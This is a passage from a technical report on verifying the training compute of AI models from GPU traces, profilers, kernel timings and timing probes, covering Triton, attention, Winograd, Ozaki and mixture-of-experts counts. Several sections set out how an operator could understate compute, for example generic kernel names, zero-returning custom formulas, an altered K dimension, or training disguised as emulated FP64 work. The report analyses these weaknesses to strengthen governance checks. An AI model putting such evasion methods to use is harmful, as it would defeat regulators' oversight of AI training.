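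AMD's *Triton kernel performance model in TraceLens* (2026) describes how the tool counts the operations in these kernels from the number of entries each kernel processed and the list of calls it combined. The tool first looks in the trace, where the recorded arguments give exact sizes and the kernel's name lists the calls. If the arguments are missing, it searches the files that the compiler left on disk, which list the calls in a comment but give sizes rounded to a power of two. These files are on the operator's machine, so a verifier who receives only the trace may not have them.

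In one of AMD's examples, the kernel name `triton_poi_fused__unsafe_view_mul_silu_2` lists three calls. TraceLens counts one operation per entry for `mul` and four per entry for `silu`, an activation function. It counts none for `_unsafe_view`, which does no arithmetic. The trace shows 268,435,456 entries, so the total is five times that, or about 1.34 billion operations.

These counts are also rough for a normalisation kernel, which scales each row of numbers by its overall size. TraceLens counts seven operations per entry, but the formula needs only about four: one to square the entry, one to add it to a running sum, and two multiplications. The kernel's name lists multiplication once, although the formula uses it twice, and TraceLens counts steps for every entry that the kernel needs only once per row.

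The error makes almost no difference to the total. The four fused kernels AMD lists from a single transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, perform about 2.3 billion operations in total. The two matrix products that supply the `silu` kernel perform 2.2 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. Fusion can significantly affect the total only when a fused kernel contains a matrix multiplication. TraceLens counts the compiler's own matrix-multiplication kernels through the PyTorch call instead of its Triton formulas, but a hand-written Triton kernel may have no such call.

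### Whether a kernel used tensor cores

Tensor shapes give the number of operations in a matrix product, but not whether it ran on tensor cores or on the slower general-purpose units. A verifier who wants to compare the count with the chip's peak rate needs to know which units were used, because their peak rates differ.

XProf, a profiling tool from the OpenXLA project, offers two hints about tensor-core use. OpenXLA's *GPU Kernel Stats Tool* describes a table with one row for each pairing of a kernel with the call that launched it, including the number of runs, total time and launch size. One column shows whether the kernel appears to contain common tensor-core instructions, and another shows whether the call is of a type that often uses tensor cores. OpenXLA labels both as heuristics, and the table contains neither tensor shapes nor operation counts.

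An operation's eligibility for tensor cores is weak evidence that it used them. Chu and Li profiled GPT-2, an early language model, in FP32, and none of its 96 matrix-multiplication kernels used the tensor cores. After they switched the model to BF16, the tensor cores were active for 40.5% of the time in those kernels. A tool that assumed every matrix multiplication used tensor cores would have been wrong about all 96 kernels in the FP32 run.

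### Two sources for one metric in CCL-Bench

Reading a trace does not guarantee that the operation count came from it. For GPU training runs, CCL-Bench takes the architecture from the declared workload card and calculates

operations per token = 6 × (active parameters − embedding parameters) + 12 × L × H × Q × S

where L is the number of layers, H the size of each attention head, Q the number of heads and S the length of the text. (Embedding parameters are the lookup table that turns tokens into numbers.) It multiplies the result by the batch size and the text length, then divides by the step time.

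Only the step time comes from the trace, and converting the rate back into operations per step cancels it out. A card that listed half the actual number of layers and parameters would therefore halve the total, even though the trace might show twice as many matrix products as the card implies. CCL-Bench automatically checks whether the card is complete and correctly formatted. A verifier could use the kernels and tensor shapes in the same trace to get a count that doesn't depend on the card.

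For Google's TPU chips, the benchmark instead adds up a trace field called `model_flops`. XLA, the compiler that prepares programs for the TPU, writes that field, so the number presumably comes from the compiled program and not from a counter on the chip. It still depends on the operator's software, but it reflects the program that ran, so an operator could not change it simply by editing the card.

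### How much goes unmatched

Chu and Li measured how much GPU time their tool could match to PyTorch calls. When possible, the tool matches kernels to calls using an identification number that NVIDIA's software attaches to a call and to every kernel the call launches. If the number is missing, the tool either finds the labelled call that was in progress when the CPU launched the kernel or looks up the kernel in the compiler's debugging files. The first method uses the launch time because the GPU may run the kernel later. Kernel names alone are not enough, because GPT-2 runs the same matrix multiplication under one name in each of its 12 layers.

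For compiled versions of GPT-2 and an attention layer, the tool matched 95–100% of kernel time. For an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, it left more than 85% of kernel time unmatched. The LSTM ran through cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, which does not label the kernels it launches. These results show that matching can work for language models, but the tests covered only forward passes of three small workloads on one GPU. They did not measure how well matching works for a training run on thousands of GPUs, with communication kernels and custom code.

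The time spent in unmatched kernels limits how many operations they could have performed, because no kernel can exceed the chip's peak rate, but their share of the time can differ from their share of the operations. If 5% of kernel time is unmatched and the matched kernels ran at half the peak rate, the unmatched kernels can add at most 5 ÷ (95 × 0.5), or about 11%, to the count. With 85% unmatched, the count would be useless because the unmatched kernels could add more than eleven times the matched total.

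Shapes can also be missing from part of a trace. Many inference systems use CUDA graphs to launch kernels in groups. According to AMD's *Generate a PyTorch inference performance report*, when TraceLens has only a trace of a run that uses these graphs, its shape analysis covers only the kernels outside the graph. This affects training compute estimates when the operator uses such a system to generate private training data, because the EU total includes that work.

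### Names, shapes and formulas the operator controls

An operator can lower the estimated operation count through kernel names, without changing any numbers in the trace. In PyTorch 2.4 and 2.5, the compiler gives its Triton kernels generic names such as `triton_0` unless the user changes a setting. TraceLens then finds no calls in the name and reports zero operations. Later versions use descriptive names by default, but the operator can switch them off. Someone who writes a custom kernel can give it any name, including that of an operation that needs little compute.

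The person running the program can influence the formulas just as easily. FlopCounterMode lets them supply the formula for a custom call, and PyTorch's own example is a formula that returns zero, intended for calls with negligible arithmetic. A verifier should supply the formulas or read each one that person added.

Launch sizes can partly verify kernel names and tensor shapes. *VortexSynth* (2026), a method for building small test programs that imitate real GPU workloads, uses a property from a kernel's name only if the measured launch size agrees with it. Suppose the name of the X · W1 kernel indicates 128×128 tiles, with one thread block per tile. The output has 8,192 rows and 16,384 columns, so the kernel should launch 64 × 128 = 8,192 blocks. A different number needs explaining, but it doesn't necessarily mean the name or shapes are wrong, since some kernels assign several tiles to each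 block or split one tile among several blocks.

This check can miss a false value of K, the dimension that the two matrices share, because the number of blocks depends on the size of the output, which is the same for any K. An operator who halved K in one record would halve the operation count for that product, but the launch size would still fit and the kernel would only look inefficient.

Neighbouring kernels can close the gap in an ordinary feed-forward block. The outputs of X · W1, H · W2 and Xᵀ · dH′ have 2^27, 2^25 and 2^26 entries. Each of the three dimensions appears in exactly two of these outputs, so multiplying the three sizes together and taking the square root gives the product of the dimensions:

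operations per product = 2 × √(2^27 × 2^25 × 2^26) = 2^40 ≈ 1.10×10^12

This matches the count from the shapes, and it requires only the launch sizes, the tile sizes and knowing that the three kernels belong to the same block. But the launch sizes are in the same file as the shapes, so an operator willing to rewrite the file could change both consistently. The check is therefore better at detecting mistakes and careless edits than at detecting deliberate forgery.

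Operators may also have legitimate reasons to withhold these details. CCL-Bench notes that traces can reveal proprietary information such as a cluster's layout or a model's sequence of calls. It allows contributors to run the analysis themselves and submit only the results, which makes the results impossible to audit. It also mentions removing call names and altering timings as possible ways to anonymise traces. Removing the names would prevent a verifier from matching kernels to formulas, and altering the timings would make any estimate based on kernel durations less reliable.

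## How operation counts carry over between kernel types

Counting operations from tensor shapes works when a kernel does the multiplication that its formula describes, but many kernels don't. Some reach the same result with fewer operations than 2MNK, some repeat work, and some do arithmetic to which 2MNK doesn't apply. Using the wrong formula causes an error of between about 1% and a factor of more than 30, depending on the kernel.

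### Convolutions with fewer multiplications

A convolution slides a small filter across an image and multiplies the two at each position. With a 3×3 filter, each output value takes nine multiplications, so a 2×2 patch of outputs takes 36. Winograd's method transforms the filter and a 4×4 patch of the input, multiplies them entry by entry, and transforms the result back. The entry-by-entry step takes 16 multiplications instead of 36, which *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) gives as a 2.25-fold reduction.

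The transforms also require arithmetic. *Fast Convolution based on Winograd Minimum Filtering* (2021) treats them as separate stages of the method, and *Face Recognition with Hybrid Efficient Convolution Algorithms on FPGAs* (2018) counts 84 operations for them. Including the transforms, Winograd's method takes 100 operations for a single filter on a single-channel image, while the ordinary method takes 68 (36 multiplications and 32 additions).

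The saving appears in layers with many channels, because the kernel can transform each input patch once for all the filters and transform back only after adding up the input channels. With 64 input and 64 output channels, the ordinary method takes about 295,000 operations per patch. Winograd's takes about 135,000, a reduction by a factor of 2.19, if the kernel has transformed the filters in advance.

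The tensor shapes are the same for both methods, so a count from shapes would be more than twice the executed count for a Winograd kernel. The kernel's name may reveal which method ran. Winograd kernels may be one reason Prashanthi and colleagues' profiler counted fewer operations for YOLO than they calculated.

Fourier methods also replace the convolution with an entry-by-entry multiplication of two transforms. They save more operations when the filter is larger, so no single correction factor covers them. Neither method matters much for language models, which consist mainly of matrix products and attention.

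### Attention in numbers

Each attention head in a language model computes three lists of d numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies every query by every key, which produces an N×N table of scores for a text of N tokens. A function called softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies the weights by the values. Each of the two products takes 2N²d operations, so the forward pass takes 4N²d.

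In the table below, Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and P holds the attention weights. dO and dS are the gradients for the output and the scores. The sequence has 8,192 tokens, the head dimension is 128, and there is no mask.

| Pass | Matrix products | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Q·Kᵀ, P·V | 3.44×10^10 |
| Backward, standard | Pᵀ·dO, dO·Vᵀ, dS·K, dSᵀ·Q | 6.87×10^10 |
| Backward, fused | The same four, and Q·Kᵀ again | 8.59×10^10 |

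*LazyFlash* (2026), a method for training on long texts, gives the standard ratio of four matrix products in the backward pass to two in the forward pass, so the backward pass does twice the work. FlashAttention, a family of fused kernels that do all of attention in one launch, adds a fifth product to the backward pass. The table of attention weights for this one head has 67 million entries and would take up 134 MB in a 16-bit format. *FlashAttention* (2022) avoids storing it by keeping a few statistics for each row and recomputing the weights from the queries and keys during the backward pass, which requires the extra product.

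*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) accordingly multiplies the forward count by 2.5 to get the backward count, and *FlashAttention-3* (2024) does the same for the H100. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel for the B200, a newer NVIDIA chip, that was designed to run faster than its predecessors but still computes the fifth product. Over both passes, the head needs 1.03×10^11 model operations, and a fused kernel executes 1.20×10^11, which is 17% more (a ratio of 3.5/3).

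The formula for the forward pass also agrees with a measurement. In a profile of the unmasked B200 kernel, Stashuk and colleagues recorded about 2,048 cycles of tensor-core activity for each block of 128 keys, which is how long the two products should take.

Under the EU rules, providers may leave out the fifth product because the kernel repeats it to save memory. Unlike a repeated feed-forward product, it does not appear as a separate entry in a kernel timeline, so the verifier has to know that the kernel is fused and subtract a fifth of its backward count.

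Published formulas for this correction need checking. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) covers an older approach, in which the operator repeats both matrix products in attention's forward pass. For a text of s tokens and a layer of width h, it lists 24sh² + 4s²h operations for the forward pass, three times as many for the forward and backward passes together, and 4s²h for the repeated products. It gives the ratio of executed to model operations as about 1 + s/(6h), but the listed counts give about 1 + s/(18h). Using the printed ratio would therefore overstate the recomputation threefold.

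### Causal masks

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For N tokens, this leaves N(N+1)/2 pairs instead of N², or just over half. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on a model that edits its own text, uses this exact number of pairs, though it counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation.

Dao halves the attention count when measuring a single kernel but not when reporting the speed of a whole training run. He acknowledges that one could argue for halving there too, and keeps the full count for consistency with earlier papers. The formula in CCL-Bench has the same unhalved term. The effect on the total depends on the length of the text. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide, like the feed-forward block in the previous section, the errors relative to the model operations under a causal mask are:

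| Text length in tokens | Attention not halved | Fused recomputation left in |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | +14% | +2.4% |
| 131,072 | +73% | +12% |

Both errors fit within the Commission's 30% margin at 8,192 tokens, but at 131,072 tokens, failing to halve the attention operation count puts the estimate far outside it. A verifier therefore needs the distribution of text lengths in the training data as well as the total number of tokens.

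A kernel executes slightly more than half of the operations for the full score table, because it works on whole blocks. The forward kernel of Stashuk and colleagues handles 256 queries at a time and compares them with blocks of 128 keys. They report that for 8,192 tokens it computes 2,112 of the table's 4,096 blocks, or 51.6%. They reduced this to 50.8% by skipping blocks on the diagonal that the mask hides completely. At 1,024 tokens, the shares before and after this change are 62.5% and 56.3%. Halving the full count is therefore a good approximation for long texts, but for short ones it can miss a fifth of the executed operations.

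In some kernels, the operation count also depends on the data. The same B200 kernel has a shortcut for causal attention that can fail numerical checks. If it does, a second launch recomputes the affected block of 256 queries. *LazyFlash* lowers the count by randomly skipping blocks in the backward pass, with a probability that depends on the size of the error signal. Two training steps with identical tensor shapes can therefore execute different numbers of operations, and only a hardware counter would show the difference.

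### Expert layers and structured sparsity

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The formula 2MNK still holds for each expert, with M as the number of tokens it receives. M is hard to find when one kernel runs all the experts together, because the split of tokens among them is stored as data in GPU memory. A record of tensor shapes may then show only the total number of tokens and the size of all the experts' weights.

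Suppose a layer has 64 experts and sends each token to eight. Applying the formula for one expert to eight times the number of tokens gives the correct operation count, as long as the kernel does no extra work. Counting all 64 experts for every token would give eight times too many operations. Some implementations do extra work because they reserve a fixed number of places for each expert and fill the unused ones with zeros. If they reserve 25% more places than there are tokens to fill them, the executed count rises by 25%. Small groups of tokens also increase tile padding, and training frameworks can miscount expert layers.

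Structured sparsity, the zero-skipping mode of recent NVIDIA tensor cores, halves the operations executed in a matrix product from 2MNK to MNK. At least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero, and the tensor cores skip the multiplications for those two. NVIDIA's advertised peak rates for this mode include the skipped multiplications, so they are twice the rates for ordinary matrices. Using a sparse peak rate for an ordinary workload therefore doubles the compute estimate.

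### Arithmetic outside the tensor cores

Softmax runs on the GPU's general-purpose cores and on its special units for functions such as exponentials. It takes about five operations per score, which adds roughly 1% to the forward count of the attention head above, so leaving it out hardly affects the total.

Arithmetic outside the matrix products can still take a large share of the time. Dao notes that an A100 can perform only 19.5 TFLOP/s of FP32 arithmetic outside the tensor cores, a sixteenth of its 16-bit peak, so each of these operations takes 16 times as long. The gap has since grown. *FlashAttention-4* reports that the 16-bit rate of the tensor cores increased from 1 to 2.25 PFLOP/s (quadrillion operations per second) between the H100 and the B200, while the number of special-function units stayed the same. Stashuk and colleagues cite an estimate that one block of attention on a B200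 needs 2,048 cycles for its matrix products and another 2,048 for its exponentials, although there is only one exponential for every 512 operations in the products.

In the unmasked case, the paper's own kernel approximates each exponential with multiply-adds and integer instructions on the general-purpose cores instead of using the special units. A profiler would therefore count a different number of floating-point instructions for the same model.

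Scans, which compute running totals along a sequence and are used in some alternatives to attention, have a similar problem. Computing the running totals of 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 additions. A common parallel method finishes in ten rounds but takes 9,217 additions, and another takes about 2,000. The sequence length alone does not show which method ran. As with softmax, this uncertainty has little effect on the total when matrix products account for most of the operations.

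### High precision from low-precision products

The largest departure from 2MNK comes from scientific computing. Simulations often need FP64, which uses 64 bits per number, but chip makers have concentrated on the shorter formats that AI uses. *Ozaki Scheme II* (Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura, 2025) lists the B200's peak as 40 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 4,500 trillion in INT8, an 8-bit integer format. This difference makes it worthwhile to build one FP64 matrix product out of many INT8 ones.

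The original Ozaki scheme splits each matrix into k slices, each holding a few of the digits of every entry. The tensor cores multiply pairs of slices without rounding errors, and the program adds up the results. This needs k(k+1)/2 matrix products, which is 28 for seven slices and 36 for eight. With seven slices, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 3.85 trillion INT8 operations instead of 137.4 billion FP64 operations.

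Ozaki and colleagues propose a second scheme that needs fewer products. It computes the remainders of the result after division by several small numbers and reconstructs the full result from them. The number of products grows in proportion to the number of divisors, instead of with the square of the number of slices. On one GH200, a chip with the same peak rates as the H100, the scheme reached the equivalent of 56.6 to 80.2 TFLOP/s in FP64, while the chip's FP64 tensor cores reached 61.9.

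Other formats have different multipliers. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) explains that FP8 needs more slices than INT8 because each FP8 number holds fewer digits. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) describes a version of the second scheme that takes 37 FP8 products for each FP64 product, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) adapts both schemes to 4-bit numbers.

The multiplier may be unknown even when the method and format are known. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) points out that the number of slices depends on how many significant digits the inputs have. If the entries of a matrix differ greatly in size, the original scheme may need an extremely large number of slices, according to *Analysis of Floating-Point Matrix Multiplication Computed via Integer Arithmetic* (2025).

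AI training has little use for FP64, so emulating it rarely affects the count for a training run. It matters when a verifier examines a cluster that also runs simulations. A simulation that uses these schemes could perform about 30 times as many tensor operations as you would expect from its FP64 arithmetic, and might look like undeclared training. An operator could also pass off real training as emulated FP64 work. The verifier would have to inspect the kernels, because the number of tensor operations would be consistent with both explanations.

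### Predicting counts from code

Custom kernels may fit none of these families, but an analyst who has the code can try to work out the count by reading it. *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models could do this. The models had to predict, without running the kernel, how many floating-point operations it would perform and how many bytes it would move to and from GPU memory. Dividing operations by bytes gives the kernel's arithmetic intensity, which engineers use to judge whether arithmetic or memory limits its speed.

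The study used five kernels from scientific and graphics programs, none of them a matrix multiplication or attention. Each kernel had four versions: the original, one with different compiler settings or inputs, one with neutral names and no comments, and one that also swapped FP32 and FP64. Combining these with several programming interfaces and four GPUs (NVIDIA's A10, A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X) gave 179 cases. Each model attempted every case five times with each prompting method, for 895 runs per method.

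With source code alone, 8–14% of the predictions of arithmetic intensity were within a factor of 1.20 of the profiler's value, depending on the model. Adding the compiled machine code raised this to 26–32%. Most of the remaining error came from memory traffic, which depends on what the chip's caches hold. A verifier needs only operation counts, and 59–88% of the predictions of those were within the same factor when the models had machine code. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 16% with source code alone to 88%.

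Its results varied widely between kernels and GPUs. The table gives the share of its predictions within a factor of 1.20 when it had the machine code:

| Kernel | Operations, NVIDIA GPUs | Operations, MI300X | Arithmetic intensity, all four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles of a robot arm | 98–100% | 68% | 12–67% |
| Forces between molecules | 98–100% | 57% | 2–100% |
| Particle filter | 98–100% | 65% | 0% |
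| Particle collisions | 95–100% | 80% | 5–55% |
| Image diffusion | 88–98% | 73% | 0–78% |

A factor of 1.20 would fit within the Commission's 30% margin, so the results for NVIDIA GPUs look useful, but the selection of kernels made the task easier. Bolet and colleagues left out kernels whose operation count differed between NVIDIA GPUs. In one of these, threads compete for the same memory and retry when they fail, and the count varied by 37% for the same code and input. They also did not compare the language models with conventional programs that count operations from code.

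Asking a model the same question several times is a weak check on its answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's five predictions of arithmetic intensity agreed to within a factor of 1.20 in 51 of the 179 cases, but all five were wrong in 23 of those 51. A verifier would also have to confirm that the machine code the operator supplied is the code that ran.

### Source-level counts and profiler counts

Operation counts from source code and from a profiler can differ even when both are correct. *Counting Without Running* (Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark of 577 kernels, traced several of the causes. On NVIDIA GPUs, a single division becomes an approximation followed by multiply-adds that refine it. Dividing FP64 numbers also adds an FP32 instruction, so a profiler can report FP32 operations for a program whose source contains none. Functions such as cosine expand in a similar way.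 The compiler also removes repeated computations of the same expression, which lowers the count.

Profilers also follow conventions of their own. In the 2026 study, Bolet and colleagues examined why GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated the robot-arm kernel on the MI300X by 26%. AMD's profiler reported 173 operations per thread, and the model predicted 218. The difference had two parts:

- 27 operations came from packed instructions, which process two numbers at once. The model counted both numbers, while the profiler's convention counts a packed instruction as if it processed one.
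- 18 operations came from instructions that prepare or correct the numbers in a division. The model counted them as arithmetic, and the profiler doesn't.

If a FLOP is any single addition or multiplication, the model was right about the first 27. In that case, the kernel performed 200 operations per thread, and the profiler's figure was 13.5% too low. NVIDIA's profiler can also overcount, because its FP16 count may include multiply-add instructions that the compiler inserted only to write a constant, even in programs with no FP16 arithmetic.

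These differences affect instructions outside the tensor cores, so they barely change the total for a language model. They matter more when a verifier tests a counter with a small non-matrix kernel, as Czaja and colleagues did with their assembly programs on an Intel processor. A mismatch of 10–25% in such a test could come from the counting convention, so the verifier would need to read the machine code before concluding the counter was faulty.

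## Inferring work from how long kernels take

An analyst with no tensor shapes or counters may still know how long a GPU was busy, which sets an upper limit on the number of operations it performed. To estimate how many operations a kernel performed, the analyst also has to know the kind of kernel and how efficiently it ran.

### An upper limit from time alone

The limit is

operations ≤ peak rate × duration

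A kernel that runs for one millisecond on an H100 can execute at most 989 billion 16-bit operations, and it may execute none if it only copies data.

This limit can show that a declared operation count is too high if the count exceeds what the chip could have completed. It can't show that a count is too low, because the kernels would just look inefficient. A developer near a legal threshold has more reason to declare too few operations than too many.

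The limit can still show that an operator did not cross a threshold, and kernel timelines can lower it. If timelines from the 30-day run on 10,000 H100s show that kernels capable of using tensor cores ran for only 30% of the time, the 16-bit limit on tensor-core operations falls from 2.56×10^25 to 7.7×10^24. The GPU's general-purpose cores are too slow to bring the total up to 10^25. This argument depends on kernel names and start and end times being reported honestly.

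### The roofline model and its inversion

Many kernels run far below peak because memory cannot supply numbers fast enough. The roofline model describes this with two limits:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can move to and from its memory, about 3.35 trillion on an H100. Operations per byte is the arithmetic intensity from the previous section. The two limits are equal at 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. A kernel is memory-bound if it does fewer operations per byte than that, and compute-bound if it does more.

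The product X · W1 from the feed-forward block is compute-bound. Adding two large 16-bit matrices entry by entry is memory-bound, because each addition requires reading four bytes and writing two. If both kernels reach their limits and run for 1.11 milliseconds on an H100, they compare as follows:

| | Matrix product X · W1 | Adding two matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per byte | 2,340 | 0.17 |
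| Attainable rate | 989 TFLOP/s | 0.56 TFLOP/s |
| Operations in 1.11 ms | 1.10×10^12 | 6.2×10^8 |

The matrix product performs about 1,800 times as many operations in the same time.

An analyst can set an upper limit on a kernel's operation count by multiplying its duration by the attainable rate instead of the peak rate. For the addition, this lowers the limit from 1.1 trillion operations to 0.62 billion. But calculating the attainable rate requires the arithmetic intensity, which usually comes from the tensor shapes, and the shapes already give the operation count. The duration is then mainly useful for checking the shapes.

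Knowing that a kernel is a matrix multiplication isn't enough to infer its work from its duration either. Suppose a language model generating text multiplies one token at a time by the 4,096×16,384 weight matrix W1. The weights take up 134 MB, so the H100 needs at least 40 microseconds to read them, and it performs 0.13 billion operations in that time. If the model processes 256 tokens together, it performs 34 billion operations, but the minimum time rises only to 43 microseconds. An estimate from duration could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 200 for a system that generates private training data.

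Real kernels also fall short of the roofline. In MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance*, a chapter of an online book on GPU programming, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 BF16 matrices on a B200 takes 87.00 microseconds on average. That is about 1,580 TFLOP/s, or 70% of the chip's peak. The next kernel, which sets every negative entry of the result to zero, takes 11.71 microseconds but does only comparisons, which don't count as FLOP. At its peak rate, the B200 could have performed 26 billion FLOP in that time.

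### Measuring the duration

A program that launches a GPU kernel usually continues without waiting for the kernel to finish. A CPU timer can therefore stop too early and measure little more than the time needed to submit the work. MLC recommends CUDA events, which are timestamps that the GPU records when it reaches chosen points in its queue. The interval between two events covers all the work queued between them, including copies, as well as any idle gaps.

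The calculated rate depends on the interval used. In MLC's example, the matrix product and the kernel after it together take 105.152 microseconds, measured with events. Dividing the matrix product's operations by this time gives 1,307 TFLOP/s, while dividing them by the product's own duration gives 1,580 TFLOP/s. Both rates are correct for their intervals, but an analyst who multiplied the higher rate by the longer time would overstate the number of operations by 21%.

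Several other conditions change how long the same kernel takes:

- Warm-up. The first runs are slower. For a 2,048-wide matrix product on a B200, MLC found that times were still falling after 50 runs but had settled by 500.
- Cache contents. If a test reuses the same matrices, some of the data may still be in the chip's cache, which is faster than its main memory. One of the timing tools that MLC describes writes 256 MiB of other data before each run to reduce this effect.
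- Clock speed. A GPU may slow its clock when it gets hot or reaches its power limit. A compute-bound kernel at 80% of the maximum clock takes about 25% longer for the same operations. An upper limit based on the maximum clock remains valid, but a clock record would allow a tighter one.

Adding up kernel durations overstates how long the GPU was busy when kernels overlap. A GPU can run kernels from several queues at once, and even within one queue, some programs let a kernel start preparing before the previous one has finished. Two one-millisecond kernels that overlap for half a millisecond occupy the GPU for 1.5 milliseconds, but their durations add up to 2, so multiplying that sum by the peak rate would make the limit a third too high. The verifier should merge overlapping intervals before adding them up, particularly for training runs, where GPUs often exchange data while they compute.

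### Convolution layers with equal counts and unequal times

Even with careful timing, neural-network layers that need the same number of operations can take very different times to run. Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021), in *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations*, timed layers on a Quadro T2000, an NVIDIA laptop GPU. Two of the layers each needed 327.68 million operations. The one with 12,800 inputs and 12,800 outputs took 6.401 milliseconds, while the other, a convolution with 3,200 input and 3,200 output channels on a 4×4 image, took 0.454 milliseconds, about a fourteenth as long.

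Asperti and colleagues attribute the difference to parallelism, since a GPU can process many image positions at once. Under the roofline model, memory traffic could also explain it. The slower layer has 16 times as many weights to read from memory, so if both layers were memory-bound, their times should differ by a factor of about 16.

Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated the experiments on an RTX 4090, a much faster NVIDIA consumer card. They averaged 2,000 forward passes for each layer, and the variation between passes was at most a thousandth of the measured time. Experiments A to C held the calculated number of operations constant, apart from small rounding differences, and D to G increased it:

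| Experiment | Layer settings | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1×1 filters; 1×2, 2×2 and 4×4 inputs; fewer channels for larger inputs | Shorter for larger inputs |
| B | Filters from 1×1 to 30×30; input shrinks from 300×300 to 10×10; 50 to 150 channels | Rose roughly with the square of the filter width |
| C | Filters from 1×1 to 30×30; 10×10 input; fewer channels for larger filters | Irregular; layers with fewer operations sometimes took longer |
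| D | 3×3 filters; input 100 high and 1 to 650 wide | Rose in steps |
| E | 3×3 filters; 100×100 input; 1 to 650 output channels | Rose in steps |
| F | 1×1 filters; inputs 100 to 300 high; 1 to 650 output channels | Roughly proportional, with jumps |
| G | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters; input 10 high; 1 to 1,000 input channels | Nearly flat for 1×1 filters, erratic for the others |

In experiment B, the layer with 150 channels needs about 4.05 billion operations at every filter size. As the filter widened, the layer's running time rose to 0.69 milliseconds, then dropped to 0.44 once the filter was wider than 19. At those larger sizes, it ran faster than the layer with 100 channels, which needs only 1.8 billion operations. The RTX 4090 can perform about 83 trillion FP32 operations per second, so it could have performed at most 57 billion in 0.69 milliseconds, 14 times as many as the layer needs.

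The drop may partly reflect a change in how many operations the GPU executed. NVIDIA's library chooses among several convolution algorithms, some of which execute fewer operations than the textbook formula gives. The experiments held the textbook count constant, but Barba Roque and Cruz did not report executed counts.

The steps in experiment D came at widths of 164, 246, 328 and 492. At a height of 100, these widths give 16,400, 24,600, 32,800 and 49,200 output positions, each just above a multiple of 8,192. This would fit a kernel that assigns fixed-size tiles to the GPU's SMs in rounds, where one extra tile starts another round in which most SMs are idle. Barba Roque and Cruz suggest tiling as one possible cause, along with cache size, memory and the choice of algorithm.

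In experiment E, some of the largest jumps in running time came at 257, 385 and 513 output channels, each of which is one more than a multiple of 128. Going from 256 to 257 channels adds only 0.4% to the calculated operations. Tile padding may explain part of the extra time, in which case the number of operations the GPU executed also jumped. Layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17–20% faster than the rest, so adding a channel could shorten the running time.

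Asperti and colleagues had proposed a correction, α-FLOPs, that multiplies the operation count by

((S_K + β × (S − S_K)) ÷ S)^γ

S is the number of positions in the input, and S_K is a small number that grows slowly with the filter size. The analyst finds β and γ by timing layers on the GPU in question. On the Quadro T2000, the predicted times for four layers with 327.68 million operations ranged from 4% too low to 35% too high.

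Barba Roque and Cruz confirmed that equal operation counts do not imply equal times. They also found the same general trend, that extra image positions add less time than larger filters, though with many more jumps. They could not reproduce the accuracy of α-FLOPs, whose predictions were within about 5% in experiment A but roughly 50% too low in D. The formula also ignores the number of channels, which strongly affected the times on the RTX 4090.

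It's unclear how much of this failure comes from the newer GPU, because Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess details of the 2021 study's method. That study did not include its timing code, its software versions or the data behind its fit, and its published script contained an unexplained scaling factor. Neither study timed the matrix products of a language model, which tend to repeat the same shapes at every training step. A verifier could time those shapes on the same type of GPU, but would again need to know what they are.

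### Timing probes on an untrusted GPU

The methods so far rely on times recorded by the operator's machine. A verifier could instead send the GPU a task and time the reply with their own clock. If other work is competing for the same hardware, the reply should take longer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, a paper from February 2026, tested four such probes for cases where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it:

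- The hash probe asks the GPU to find an input whose hash (a short, unpredictable code calculated from data) falls below a target. The GPU has to try many inputs, each of which also requires a block of memory.
- The sequential probe asks the GPU to square a large number over and over, keeping only a remainder each time. Each step needs the previous result, so more cores cannot shorten the chain.
- The matrix probe asks for products of large matrices, which use the tensor cores. The verifier can check an answer with random vectors, without repeating the whole multiplication.
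- The memory probe requires the GPU to keep a large block of random data in its own memory and to hash it on request. If the operator has moved the block to the host computer's memory, the reply takes longer.

Monfared and colleagues ran the hash and sequential probes on a T4, a small NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and the matrix and memory probes on an H100. They then repeated the probes while a language model generated text on the same GPU. The hash probe slowed down more with a larger model. The mean times for the sequential and matrix probes were:

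| Model running at the same time | Memory used by the model | Sequential probe, T4 | Matrix probe, H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.13 s | 2.26 s |
| TinyLlama-1.1 | 2 GB | 6.87 s (+34%) | 3.00 s (+33%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 GB | 9.25 s (+80%) | 3.80 s (+68%) |
| Llama-2 | 12 GB | 6.04 s (+18%) | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48 GB | Not reported | 4.69 s (+107%) |

On an otherwise idle T4, the sequential probe's running time had a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds, and every model slowed the probes by much more than that. The hash probe is much noisier because finding a solution depends on luck. Its solve times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of 100 solve times still has a standard error of 10%.

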